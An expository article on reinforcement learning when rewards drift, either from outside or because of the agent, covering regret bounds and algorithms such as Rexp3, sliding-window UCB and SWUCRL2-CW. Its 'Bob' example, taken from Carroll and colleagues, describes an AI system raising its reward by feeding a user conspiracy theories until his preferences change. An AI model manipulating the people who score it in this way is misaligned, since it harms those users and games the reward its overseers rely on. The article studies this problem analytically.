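# Non-stationary reinforcement learning when rewards drift from outside and when the agent changes them

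## Two reasons a reward can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The designer chooses the rule that sets this number so that an agent that earns a high total has also done the job. In the maze example of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the agent receives −1 for every time step, so the shortest way out earns the highest total. The basic theory assumes that the rule never changes. Non-stationary reinforcement learning is the study of cases where it can change, so that the same action in the same situation may earn a different reward later.

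A reward can change because of events outside the agent's control or because of the agent's own actions. Demand for taxis, for example, rises at rush hour whatever any single taxi does. By contrast, a recommender system, the software that picks what a person sees next, can change what that person likes and therefore how many clicks the system gets. Such an agent can increase its reward by changing the person whose responses determine it.

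### Bandits, Markov decision processes and policies

In the simplest setting, the bandit problem, the agent's situation does not change. It faces the same set of actions in every round, picks one and receives a reward. The name comes from gambling machines ("one-armed bandits"), and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) gives the usual picture of an agent in a room full of them with a fixed number of pulls. The agent observes only the reward of the action it picked, as the protocol in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) specifies, so it has to spend some rounds on machines that may turn out to be poor. A website that tests several headlines by counting clicks has the same problem.

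In most tasks, the situation also changes as the agent acts. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a task with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

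A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In an MDP, it maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. A bandit has no states, so *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) lets the policy depend on past actions and rewards instead. Researchers usually evaluate a policy by its regret, the reward of a chosen comparison strategy minus the reward the learner obtained.

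One can treat a bandit as an MDP with a single state. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) includes in this description the condition that the agent's actions do not change future reward distributions. Under this condition, pulling a lever cannot wear it out, and showing a headline cannot make readers tired of it.

### What "stationary" means

A problem is stationary when P and R, the rules that turn states and actions into next states and rewards, are the same at every time step. The state itself may change constantly. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns +10 for touching a certain object. If a new kind of object appears that the robot should leave alone, the robot has more to learn, but its old knowledge remains correct. If touching the original object starts to bring punishment, the reward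 function itself has changed and the old knowledge is wrong.

Whether a bandit is non-stationary can depend on how it is described. Liu and colleagues build a bandit with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. For the second, a fair coin flip before every round sets the chance of a reward to either 0 or 1. The bandit looks non-stationary to someone who tracks that chance, which changes in about half of all rounds, but stationary to someone who sees only the rewards, which are a 50–50 gamble in every round. Both descriptions fit the usual definition, under which a bandit is non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time, and the agent's experience is the same under both. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a definition that does not rely on reward distributions.

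The word "nonstationary" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings, which *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) distinguishes. In bandit research, it means that the hidden condition behind the rewards may differ from one step to the next. In probability theory, a process is nonstationary only when one could predict differences between time steps in advance, such as lower rewards at night. A condition that keeps changing at random by the same rule can therefore be nonstationary in the bandit sense but stationary in the probability theory sense.

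### Outside drift and agent-caused change

Outside drift is change over time that would be the same whatever the agent did, while agent-caused change depends on the agent's past actions. The literature mostly calls these exogenous and endogenous change. Whether the agent's actions affected the rewards is a more definite question than whether a reward "changes", which may depend on how it is described.

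In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) assume outside drift, meaning that rewards and transitions "vary (independently of the policy) across time steps". They write r_t(s, a) for the mean reward of action a in state s at time t. This mean can change with t, but it doesn't depend on the agent's past choices. It is as if each time step had its own table of rewards, with a row for each state and a column for each action. The agent's action affects which row it will be in at the next step, but not the numbers in any table.

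So an agent can have plenty of influence over its future without causing any change in the reward function. A shop that orders stock is a good case, and *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses it. The stock on the shelves depends on past orders. Customer demand does not. (Cheung and colleagues do list "endogeneity" among the difficulties of their problem, but they mean only this ordinary influence of the policy on the states and actions that occur.)

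*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) expresses the distinction by writing the environment's next condition as a function F(θ, u, η), where θ is its current condition, u is the learner's action and η is everything else that affects the next condition. The drift is endogenous if F depends on u, and comes only from outside if it doesn't. If the environment is a person whose preferences determine the reward, θ is that person's preference state.

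Independence from the policy is an assumption about an application, and researchers disagree in practice about where it holds. Cheung and colleagues list healthcare operations and consumer choice among the problems their framework can model. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) treats healthcare and product recommendation as leading cases in which earlier decisions feed back into the problem. Both can be right, since a hospital's effect on next week's arrivals may be negligible while a nation's treatment policy reshapes public health over decades. The assumption can't be verified from the mathematics of r_t(s, a), so someone has to check it for each application.

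### Four drivers of change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), sorts problems by whether the driver of change is stationary, passive, active or hybrid.

With a stationary driver, the agent's tasks vary, but they come from a fixed distribution that the agent cannot influence. For example, a website's visitors may each want something different, but the mix of what they want stays the same because they always come from the same population.

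Passive change is drift that comes from outside the agent. In the survey's example, a taxi driver meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunch and in the evening, and these patterns don't depend on where the taxi went earlier. Khetarpal and colleagues report that the clear majority of experiments use passive change, which they call practical, though "less human realistic in some sense".

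Active change is change that the agent causes. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that does one job a day, either walking or running. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's return from both by a small factor. Suppose each run lowers returns by 5 per cent. After five days of running, a run earns about 7.7, less than the 8 that a robot that had only walked would still earn. But running still beats walking on the sixth day, because the wear has reduced the return from walking to about 6.2. An algorithm designed for passive change treats the wear as if it came from outside, so it compares the two options afresh each day, correctly finds that running earns more that day, and keeps running.

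Hybrid change comes from both sources at once. For example, users of a social media platform grow more or less partisan because of both political events and the posts the platform has already shown them. Khetarpal and colleagues consider this setting the most representative of many real-world applications, but less common in the literature.

Other authors use different names for the agent-caused part. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for change caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. Its main example is a content recommender that changes the make-up of its audience. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use "endogenous non-stationarity" for the change that occurs when people, institutions or other algorithms adapt to a system after its release,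 for instance when students reorganise how they study around an AI tutor. They also point out that the standard MDP cannot represent this, since its P and R do not depend on the policy.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example of an agent changing a person's preferences. An AI system serves a man called Bob, who is in one of two preference states, "natural" or "influenced", and starts out natural. At each step, the system can do nothing, or it can influence him by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Whatever state Bob is in, he is influenced at the next step if the system influences him and natural if it does nothing. Nothing else in Bob's world changes.

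Each preference state comes with its own reward function:

| Bob's preference state | Agent does nothing | Agent influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob likes to be left alone and strongly objects to the conspiracy material, while influenced Bob wants more of it and resents going without. The reward for each action depends on the preferences Bob holds when the agent takes it. The first act of influence therefore gets a reward of −100, because Bob is still natural when it happens, even though he approves of it a moment later.

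Here are the first four steps under two constant policies, one that always does nothing and one that always influences.

| Step | Always do nothing: Bob is | Reward | Total | Always influence: Bob is | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | natural | +10 | 10 | natural | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | natural | +10 | 20 | influenced | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | natural | +10 | 30 | influenced | +100 | 100 |
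| 4 | natural | +10 | 40 | influenced | +100 | 200 |

The second policy receives −100 at the first step and +100 at every later step. Its total is lower than the first policy's after two steps (0 versus 20) but higher after three (100 versus 30). Neither constant policy receives the −100 that influenced Bob assigns to inaction, which an agent receives only if it influences Bob and then stops. Influencing once and doing nothing afterwards gives −100, −100, +10 and +10 over four steps, a total of −180.

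Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as ratings that Bob might plausibly report in each condition if asked to score every action. A sceptic may still suspect that this choice guarantees the result. If natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, one could object, he ought to rate influence far below −100, and lower still for longer runs. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would go on adjusting their ratings indefinitely. That seems a fair reply to the demand for self-adjusting scores, but it leaves open whether a point of natural Bob's displeasure is worth the same as a point of influenced Bob's pleasure, and Carroll and colleagues do not settle this.

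They also apply the numbers from Bob's example to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants it, even for the times when she is tired. Many people will now sympathise at least partly with the AI's influence, so the reward table is not enough to judge whether a change in someone is for the better.

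### Why the two kinds of change can look alike

The agent that always influences Bob took the same action four times and received −100, +100, +100 and +100. In that case, the agent caused the change in reward. It would have received exactly the same rewards if an outside event had caused the change, for example if the news had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist between the first and second steps and he had stayed one whatever the agent did.

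The two Bobs differ in what the agent would have received for other actions. If it had always done nothing, the original Bob would have given +10 four times, while the Bob in the news event would have given +10 once and then −100 three times. But an agent with bandit feedback sees only the rewards of the actions it took, so it cannot tell the two cases apart from this one record.

Varying its actions can help the agent tell the two cases apart. Suppose the agent influences Bob for two steps and then does nothing for two. At step 3 it receives −100 from either man. At step 4 the original Bob has returned to natural and gives +10, while the other still gives −100. The agent receives 200 points less at step 3 than if it had carried on, and the result is this clear only because Bob recovers in a single step and no chance event interferes. With slow or lasting effects, the agent would need many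 comparable trials, which may not be available in real settings. Chandak and colleagues note that public health has one long history, so nobody can go back and try another treatment policy from the same starting point.

Old records can also mislead when the agent's own behavior caused the trend they show. If the robot has mostly been running, its log will show the return from walking falling, and a forecaster who extrapolates that trend will predict low returns from walking. But the running caused the decline, so switching to walking would stop it.

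Khetarpal and colleagues observe that one can attribute non-stationarity either to the environment or to something the agent fails to observe. On the second view, Bob's reward rule never changes; it has always depended on his preference state, which the agent does not see. Recording that state would let the agent know which version of Bob it is dealing with at each step, but would not determine whose ratings should count.

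## How much regret a drifting reward forces on a learner

When rewards drift from outside, the learner only has to track them. This is hard because an action it stopped trying long ago may have become the best one undetected. The unavoidable regret depends on how much the rewards change, and researchers know this relationship fairly precisely for bandits.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

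Suppose a learner chooses among K actions for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Write r_t(a) for the mean reward of action a in round t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a_t for the action the learner takes. Dynamic regret compares the learner with someone who knows every mean in advance and takes the best action in each round:

dynamic regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of [ max_a r_t(a) − r_t(a_t) ],

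averaged over chance. (The dynamic regret that Cheung and colleagues use for MDPs reduces to this when there is only one state.)

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) simulates a problem with three actions and 10,000 rounds. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 throughout, and action 2 does so with probability 0.3. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, except for 2,000 rounds in the middle when the probability is 0.9. Always taking action 1 gives an expected total reward of 5,000, and so does always taking action 3. Taking action 3 in those 2,000 rounds and action 1 in the rest gives 5,800. A learner could therefore match the best single action and still have a dynamic regret of 800.

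The gap between the best fixed choice and the best choice for each moment can grow in proportion to the horizon T. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, describe a problem in which the costs change once, halfway through, and the gap is T/4.

To limit how much the rewards can change, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, take the largest change in any action's mean between one round and the next, and add these changes up over the run. The variation budget V is an upper limit on the total:

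sum over t = 1, …, T − 1 of [ max_a | r_{t+1}(a) − r_t(a) | ] ≤ V.

In the three-action example, the mean reward of action 3 rises by 0.5 and later falls by 0.5, so the total variation is 1. The budget limits only this total, so the rewards may change at any time, in a few large jumps or thousands of tiny steps.

The total also includes changes that don't affect which action is best. If the means of all actions rise and fall together, the variation can be very large while the same action stays best. The results below therefore concern the worst sequence of rewards that fits within the budget, and a particular sequence may be much easier.

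### When the drift is too fast for any learner

If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does every learner's worst-case regret, which means that the average regret per round never approaches zero in the worst case. Besbes and colleagues proved this in 2013 for learners that minimise a changing cost function, and the lower bound in their 2019 bandit paper implies the same for bandits.

Suppose there are two actions and the budget allows an average change of 0.01 per round. One action could be better than the other by 0.27 for 27 rounds, after which a coin flip decides which is better for the next 27 rounds, and so on. Each switch uses up 0.27 of the budget, which is 0.01 per round over 27 rounds. In each block of 27 rounds, the learner can try each action about 13 times, which is too few to tell reliably which is better when rewards are noisy. By the time it has a good idea, the answer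 may have changed. A longer run adds more blocks, and the learner loses about as much in each one.

If V grows more slowly than T, a learner can do better. The periods when rewards stay roughly constant get longer as the horizon grows, so the learner has more time to learn within each one.

### The restart bound, step by step

A simple method can take advantage of this by running a learner that works well against a fixed comparison action and erasing the learner's memory every Δ rounds. Besbes and colleagues call their version Rexp3 because it restarts a randomised learner called Exp3. In their proof, they bound the regret in each block of Δ rounds and then add up the bounds.

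**Split the regret of a block.** Let b be the action with the highest total mean reward over the block. The dynamic regret in the block is then

sum of [ max_a r_t(a) − r_t(b) ] + sum of [ r_t(b) − r_t(a_t) ],

where both sums run over the rounds of the block. The first sum is the cost of comparing with one fixed action instead of the best action for each moment. The second is the cost of having to learn which action b is.

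Here, the comparison action b gets its score from the reward functions that occurred. The number r_t(b) is b's mean reward under the reward function for round t, when the learner may have taken a different action.

An average of n noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√n. In a block of Δ rounds, a learner can try each of K actions about Δ/K times, so it can't reliably detect differences smaller than about √(K/Δ). If it takes an action that is worse by this much for the whole block, it loses about Δ × √(K/Δ) = √(KΔ). The regret bound for Exp3 is about 2.6 × √(ΔK log K) per block, which has the same form with an extra factor of √(log K).

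The first sum, which measures the loss from comparing with one action, is at most 2ΔV_j, where V_j is the total variation within block j. This is because b is never more than 2V_j worse than the best action of the moment. If another action c beat b by more than 2V_j in some round of the block, c would be better than b in every round, since no action's mean can move by more than V_j within the block and c would stay ahead even if its mean fell by V_j and b's rose by V_j. Then c would have the higher total, which contradicts the choice of b. The sum therefore has at most Δ terms of at most 2V_j each.

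**Add up the blocks.** There are about T/Δ blocks, and their variations V_j add up to at most V. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm in the learning cost, the total regret is at most about

(T/Δ) × √(KΔ) + 2ΔV = T√(K/Δ) + 2ΔV.

**Choose Δ.** Longer blocks reduce the first term, because the learner starts from scratch less often. They increase the second, because the rewards have more time to move while the comparison action stays fixed. Ignoring the factor 2, the two terms are equal when

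Δ = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3),

and each of them is then K^(1/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3). The restart method therefore has regret of this order.

In the 2013 paper, Besbes and colleagues proved that the same calculation works for other learners and other kinds of feedback. The first term becomes the number of blocks times the learner's regret against the best fixed choice in one block, and the second term is still 2ΔV.

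### Why a cleverer learner cannot do much better

In the worst case, a learner that watches for changes can improve on the regret of one that erases everything at fixed intervals only by constant and logarithmic factors. Besbes and colleagues proved that for every learner and every budget V between 1/K and T/K, some sequence of rewards within the budget causes regret of at least a constant times K^(1/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

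The construction is the coin-flip example above with better-chosen numbers. In every block, one action drawn at random is slightly better than the rest. As Wei and Srivastava (2021) explain in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, in blocks of length Δ, a gap of √(K/Δ) is about as large as it can be while remaining hard to detect in time, and it adds about √(KΔ) regret per block. Experience in one block doesn't help the learner in the next, because the next draw is independent. Making the blocks as short as the budget permits gives the same Δ as in the restart method.

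These rewards don't react to the learner. Someone could draw the whole sequence before the first round, and the learner would still lose this much on average. So outside drift is enough to force the regret, even without a hostile opponent.

### One case in numbers

With a million rounds, two actions and a variation budget of 10, the formula gives blocks of about 2,700 rounds, so the learner restarts about 370 times. The regret is about 27,000 before constants and logarithms, or 0.027 a round. If the rewards never changed, the corresponding figure would be √(KT), or about 1,400, so drift makes the regret roughly 19 times as large.

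Other budgets give the following figures for the same horizon and number of actions:

| Variation budget V | Block length Δ | Regret, before constants and logarithms | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,600 | 12,600 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 27,000 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 580 | 58,000 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 126,000 | 0.126 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 585,000 | 0.585 |

Regret grows with the cube root of the total drift V, so eight times as much drift only doubles the regret. If V stays fixed, making the run eight times longer halves the regret per round.

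The constants in these bounds are not small. With V = 10, the full inequality for Rexp3 gives an upper limit of about 111,000, or 0.11 a round, while the lower bound is only in the low thousands. The figure of 27,000 is therefore best read as a rough scale for the regret. The theory describes how regret grows with K, V and T much more exactly than it predicts the loss in any one application.

Simulations support the growth rate. Besbes and colleagues tested a smoother algorithm related to Rexp3 on two actions whose mean rewards rose and fell in waves, with a budget of V = 3 and horizons of up to 300 million rounds. Regret grew as T^0.68, compared with the theoretical T^0.67. When the budget grew with the square root of T, the exponent was 0.81, compared with a theoretical 0.83. The waves were not designed to be the worst case, so the close match supports the upper bound somewhat more than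 the claim that no algorithm can do better.

The regret also depends on whether the drift comes in a few jumps or in many small steps. If the rewards change only at a known number N of breakpoints and stay constant between them, the unavoidable regret is of order √(KNT). For the case above with ten breakpoints, this is about 4,500 before constants and logarithms. Ten jumps of size 1 use up the same budget of 10 as 370 steps of 0.027, but the small steps cause much more regret because they are so hard to notice. Besbes and colleagues make this point about their own lower bound, where the difficult reward sequences all change many times.

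### Setting the block length without knowing V

The calculation assumed that the designer knows V, but in most applications nobody does. The learner can't measure V directly because it never sees the rewards of the actions it didn't take.

Besbes and colleagues calculated how a wrong guess of the variation changes their bound. If the true variation is eight times the guess, the blocks are too long and the bound is four times what it would be with the right setting. If the true variation is an eighth of the guess, the learner restarts and explores more than it needs to, but the bound only doubles. Guessing high is therefore safer. A guess that is too low by a large enough factor can remove the guarantee, because the bound again grows in proportion to T.

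They also tried running several learners with different guesses under a master algorithm that gradually favours whichever earns the most reward. This approach did well in simulation, but they had no proof that it was optimal. Cheung and colleagues list several later bandit algorithms that don't require the budget as an input.

### Sliding windows and discounting

A restart discards recent observations along with old ones. Most methods that forget more selectively modify a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). For each action, UCB averages the rewards so far and adds a margin, which is larger for actions it has tried less often. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The margin makes the learner return to neglected actions from time to time.

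Ordinary UCB averages over the whole past, which can make it slow to respond to change. In the three-action example, Garivier and Moulines found that UCB quickly detected when action 3 became good, because it had tried that action so rarely that the margin was still wide. But when action 3 became bad again 2,000 rounds later, UCB took a very long time to return to action 1. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it takes another 8,000 averaging 0.4 to bring the overall average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

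A learner can also fail in the opposite way, by not noticing when a neglected action improves. UCB does well on a problem that never changes because it tries each inferior action only about log T times. Garivier and Moulines proved that any learner that explores this little must have regret of at least order T/log T, which is almost proportional to T, on some problem with just two breakpoints. Rexp3 avoids this by exploring far more, in about V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rounds, compared with about √T for a problem without drift.

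A sliding-window learner computes the averages and margins from the last τ rounds only. A discounted learner keeps all its observations but multiplies the weight of each by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in every round that passes. Both face the same choice between stale data and too little data. In the case with a million rounds and V = 10, suppose the learner divides its tries evenly between the two actions and the drift is spread evenly over the run:

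| Window τ | Typical random error in comparing the two actions | Average drift over the window |
|---|---|---|
| 270 rounds | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 2,700 rounds | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 27,000 rounds | 0.006 | 0.3 |

The learner's estimates are mostly noise with the short window, and precise but possibly outdated with the long one. The middle window keeps both errors to a few hundredths.

Wei and Srivastava recommend that window, since their formula for τ is the same as the one for the block length Δ above. They set the discount factor to γ = 1 − 1/τ, which is about 0.9996 here, so an observation 2,700 rounds old still has 37 per cent of its original weight. They proved that restarts and sliding windows, each combined with a refined version of UCB, achieve the best possible order of regret, without the logarithm of K that appears in the bound for Rexp3. Their bound for discounting has an extra factor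 of log T.

In practice, one might still prefer discounting because it stores only a weighted count and a weighted average for each action, whereas a sliding-window learner has to store every observation in its window. In the simulations by Garivier and Moulines, discounting performed almost as well as the window, and both recovered from changes much faster than ordinary UCB. They tuned the settings to the horizon and the number of breakpoints, so these results show how well the methods can perform with good information about the drift.

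### Where the derivation relies on outside drift

Besbes and colleagues assume outside drift, so the mean rewards would have been the same if the learner had taken action b throughout the block. In the restart derivation, the sum of r_t(b) over the block, computed from the reward functions that occurred, is therefore also what b would have earned. Likewise, the sum of max_a r_t(a) over the whole run is the most anyone could have earned on average, and a learner with low dynamic regret has come close to it.

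Suppose instead that the mean rewards depend on the learner's earlier actions. The step that gave 2ΔV_j used only the values of the means, so it holds for any sequence of reward functions, however it was produced. The bound on the regret from learning holds only if the learner in each block has a guarantee that still applies when rewards depend on its choices. With such a learner, the whole inequality still holds arithmetically. In their 2013 paper, Besbes and colleagues note that their analysis covers cost functions chosen one at a time in response to the learner's past choices, as long as the total variation stays within the budget.

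But we can no longer tell from the inequality what another choice would have earned. Suppose the agent can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and influences him for four steps. The reward function is then natural Bob's for one step and influenced Bob's for three. Under these functions, the comparison action "do nothing" scores +10, −100, −100 and −100, a total of −290. If the agent had actually done nothing from the start, it would have earned 40, because Bob would have stayed natural.

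The variation V depends on the agent as well as the environment. It is zero if the agent leaves Bob alone and 200 points on his rating scale if the agent always influences him. Regret measured with "do nothing" scored at 40 instead of −290 is called policy regret, and the restart bound does not limit it.

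## Algorithms that track changing rewards in sequential problems

A bandit learner that needs fresh data on an action can get it by taking that action. In an MDP, the agent must first reach a state where the action is available, and the transitions that lead there may also have changed. Tracking methods for MDPs therefore have to keep up with changes in the transitions as well as the rewards, though they still assume that the agent doesn't cause these changes.

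*Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) describes a company that sells used cars at daily auctions. The state is the number of unsold cars, the action is how many of them to list, and the reward is the revenue minus the cost of holding the rest. Dealers bid differently from day to day for reasons the company can't control, so both the revenue from a listing and the number of cars left over can drift.

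The model has a variation budget for each kind of drift. The reward budget B_r is defined as it is for bandits, except that the largest change at each step is taken over all states as well as actions. The transition budget B_p does the same for the transition probabilities, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states. For example, if an action always led to one state and now always leads to another, the change is 2.

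### The benchmark and the diameter

In an MDP, the best action depends on the agent's state, which depends on its earlier actions, so one can't pick out the best reward for each step separately. Cheung and colleagues instead freeze the MDP as it stands at step t and calculate the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if nothing ever changed again. They write this as ρ*_t and define

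dynamic regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of [ ρ*_t − r_t(s_t, a_t) ],

averaged over chance. This benchmark is convenient because it splits into separate stretches of time. The reward of the best policy for the whole run doesn't, since the state in which the agent ends one stretch affects what it can earn in the next.

A policy can sometimes beat the benchmark when its moves match the changes in reward. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and every action moves the agent to the other state. At odd steps A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and at even steps the rewards are swapped. Every frozen MDP has an average reward of 0.5, because the agent spends half its time in each state. But an agent that starts in A at step 1 earns 1 at every step as the rewards change.

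How much a policy can gain in this way depends on the budgets and on the diameter, which measures how hard it is to get around an MDP. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. The diameter D is the expected number of steps for the pair where this takes longest:

D = max over s, s′ of [ min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ].

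If we treated Bob's two preference states as ordinary states of an MDP, the diameter would be 1, because one step of influence or inaction takes him from either state to the other. A large diameter slows learning because the agent has to visit every state often enough to learn about it.

Proposition 1 in the paper by Cheung and colleagues says that for every policy that relies only on past observations,

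expected total reward ≤ sum of ρ*_t + 4(D_max + 1) × √((B_r + 2 D_max B_p) T),

where D_max is the largest diameter of any MDP in the sequence. With a million steps, a diameter of 2 and budgets of 5 each, the last term is 60,000, or 0.06 per step. No policy can beat the benchmark by more than that, so an agent with low dynamic regret has done nearly as well as possible. In the example with A and B, the rewards change by 1 at every step, so B_r is almost as large as T and the proposition permits the large gap. The proposition compares policies on one fixed sequence of MDPs, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions change the sequence.

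### How SWUCRL2-CW plans

Cheung and colleagues propose an algorithm called SWUCRL2-CW. It adapts UCRL2, a standard method for MDPs that don't change, by adding a sliding window (SW) and a step called confidence widening (CW). The algorithm works in episodes, and the agent follows a single policy during each one.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm estimates rewards and transitions from the last W steps. For each action in each state, it computes the average reward and how often each next state followed.

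**Allow for error.** It then forms a confidence region around each estimate, containing the values reasonably consistent with the data. If the agent took an action N times in a state during the window, the region for its mean reward extends 2√(2 log(SAT/δ)/N) on either side of the estimate. Here S is the number of states, A is the average number of actions per state, and δ sets the probability that some region misses the average it is meant to contain. The region for the transition probabilities has radius 2√(2S log(SAT/δ)/N) + η, where η is the widening.

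The algorithm **plans optimistically**. Among all the MDPs that fit within these regions, it finds the one with the highest long-run average reward, to within a small tolerance, and computes a policy for it. As with UCB, this optimism leads the agent to try actions it has neglected.

The agent replans when an episode ends. An episode ends when the step number reaches a multiple of W, so no policy stays in use for more than W steps. It also ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as many times during the episode as in the window before it, because the data on that action have then doubled, which makes a new plan worthwhile.

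### Why the transition region must be wider than the data suggest

A sliding window works well for bandits without widened confidence regions, but in an MDP, pooling the data from a window can give a badly wrong estimate of how easily the agent can move between states.

Cheung and colleagues show this with two states. State 1 has actions a1 and a2, and state 2 has actions b1 and b2. At any time, one action in each state moves the agent to the other state and the other action leaves it where it is. The diameter is therefore always 1. But which action moves the agent switches three times during the window. With a window of 1,000 steps, the agent's record could look like this:

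| Steps | Actions that move the agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | a2 and b2 | Takes a1 in state 1 and stays there |
| 251–500 | a1 and b1 | Takes a1 once more and moves to state 2, then takes b2 and stays |
| 501–750 | a2 and b2 | Takes b1 in state 2 and stays there |
| 751–1,000 | a1 and b1 | Takes b1 once more and moves to state 1, then takes a2 and stays |

The agent took a1 251 times and moved once, and took a2 249 times without moving. In the pooled estimate, leaving state 1 therefore takes 251 steps on average, although at any time one of the two actions would have moved the agent immediately. The data for a1 come mostly from the first quarter and the data for a2 mostly from the last, so the estimate describes an MDP that never existed. The estimated diameter is about W/4, so a longer window makes the error worse.

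The ordinary confidence regions don't solve the problem, because every MDP in them has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W). The regret bound for each step multiplies the errors in the transition estimates by the diameter of an MDP in the region, so such a large diameter makes the bound very weak.

If the region widened by η contains the current transition probabilities at the start of an episode, it contains an MDP with diameter at most D_max, and the regret bound is useful. If it doesn't, the transitions must have changed by more than η within the window. Such a change uses more than η of the budget B_p, so it can happen in only about B_p/η separate windows. In the two-state example, the three switches use 6 units of the budget in a single window.

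In the longer version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues show that the agent does not need the widening if, for every pair of states, there is one action that always has at least some minimum chance of leading from the first to the second. The two-state example fails this condition because the action that leads out of each state keeps changing. In a problem of ordering stock for a single product, they show that a mild condition on customer demand is enough to make the widening unnecessary.

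### The price of the widening

The dynamic regret of SWUCRL2-CW is at most of order

D_max × (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) × S^(2/3) × A^(1/2) × T^(3/4),

up to logarithms, if the designer knows the budgets and sets W and η accordingly. The exponent of T was 2/3 for bandits, and the widening accounts for the difference. Leaving out the factors for S, A and D_max, the main costs are:

- about T/√W from random error in the estimates,
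- about B_p W/η from windows in which the transitions changed too much,
- about ηT from planning with regions that are too wide.

The last two terms both equal √(B_p W T) when η = √(B_p W/T). Setting W = √(T/B_p) makes the first term equal to them, so all three are B_p^(1/4) T^(3/4). In the restart derivation for bandits, drift added only about VΔ to the regret, the variation times the block length, which led to the T^(2/3) rate. With a single state, there are no transitions to estimate, and SWUCRL2-CW also achieves T^(2/3) with a suitable window.

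Multiplying the drift by 16 only doubles the regret bound, but halving the bound on regret per step takes 16 times as many steps. With ten states, two actions, budgets that add up to 10 and a million steps, the formula gives about 378,000 times the diameter, before constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed a million, and the bound is useless when the diameter is 3 or more. The theorem shows that the agent eventually tracks the drift, but this can take a very long time even in a small problem.

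### Choosing the window by results

A designer who doesn't know the budgets could set W in proportion to √T. The bound then grows in proportion to the budgets instead of their fourth root, and it becomes useless once they reach about T^(1/4), which is only about 32 for a million steps.

The Bandit-over-RL method avoids this by treating the choice of settings as a bandit problem. Cheung and colleagues divide the run into blocks of equal length and list candidate pairs of W and η. Before each block, a master algorithm picks a pair, and SWUCRL2-CW restarts and uses it for the whole block. The master then receives the block's total reward and becomes more likely to pick pairs that have produced high rewards.

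Each block's starting state depends on the agent's actions in earlier blocks, so the master's past choices can affect how well each pair does in the next block. Cheung and colleagues therefore use EXP3.P, a version of Exp3 whose guarantee still holds when rewards depend on past choices. The full method achieves the same T^(3/4) bound without knowing the budgets. It favours settings whose blocks earn more reward, regardless of how the agent earned it, which matters when the agent can steer a person during a block.

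### Restarted Q-learning

The two-state example suggests avoiding transition estimates. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, do this with a form of Q-learning, which directly estimates the Q-value of each action. They use a different setting, in which the agent acts in episodes of fixed length H and starts again after each one. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and then acting optimally until the end of the episode.

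RestartQ-UCB starts by setting every Q-value to the highest total reward possible in the remaining steps. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. As rewards come in, the algorithm lowers the estimates towards the true values but keeps a margin for uncertainty and drift. After a fixed number of episodes, it erases everything and starts again. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a total budget of 10 and a million steps, the schedule formula gives about 37 restarts, or one every 2,700 episodes.

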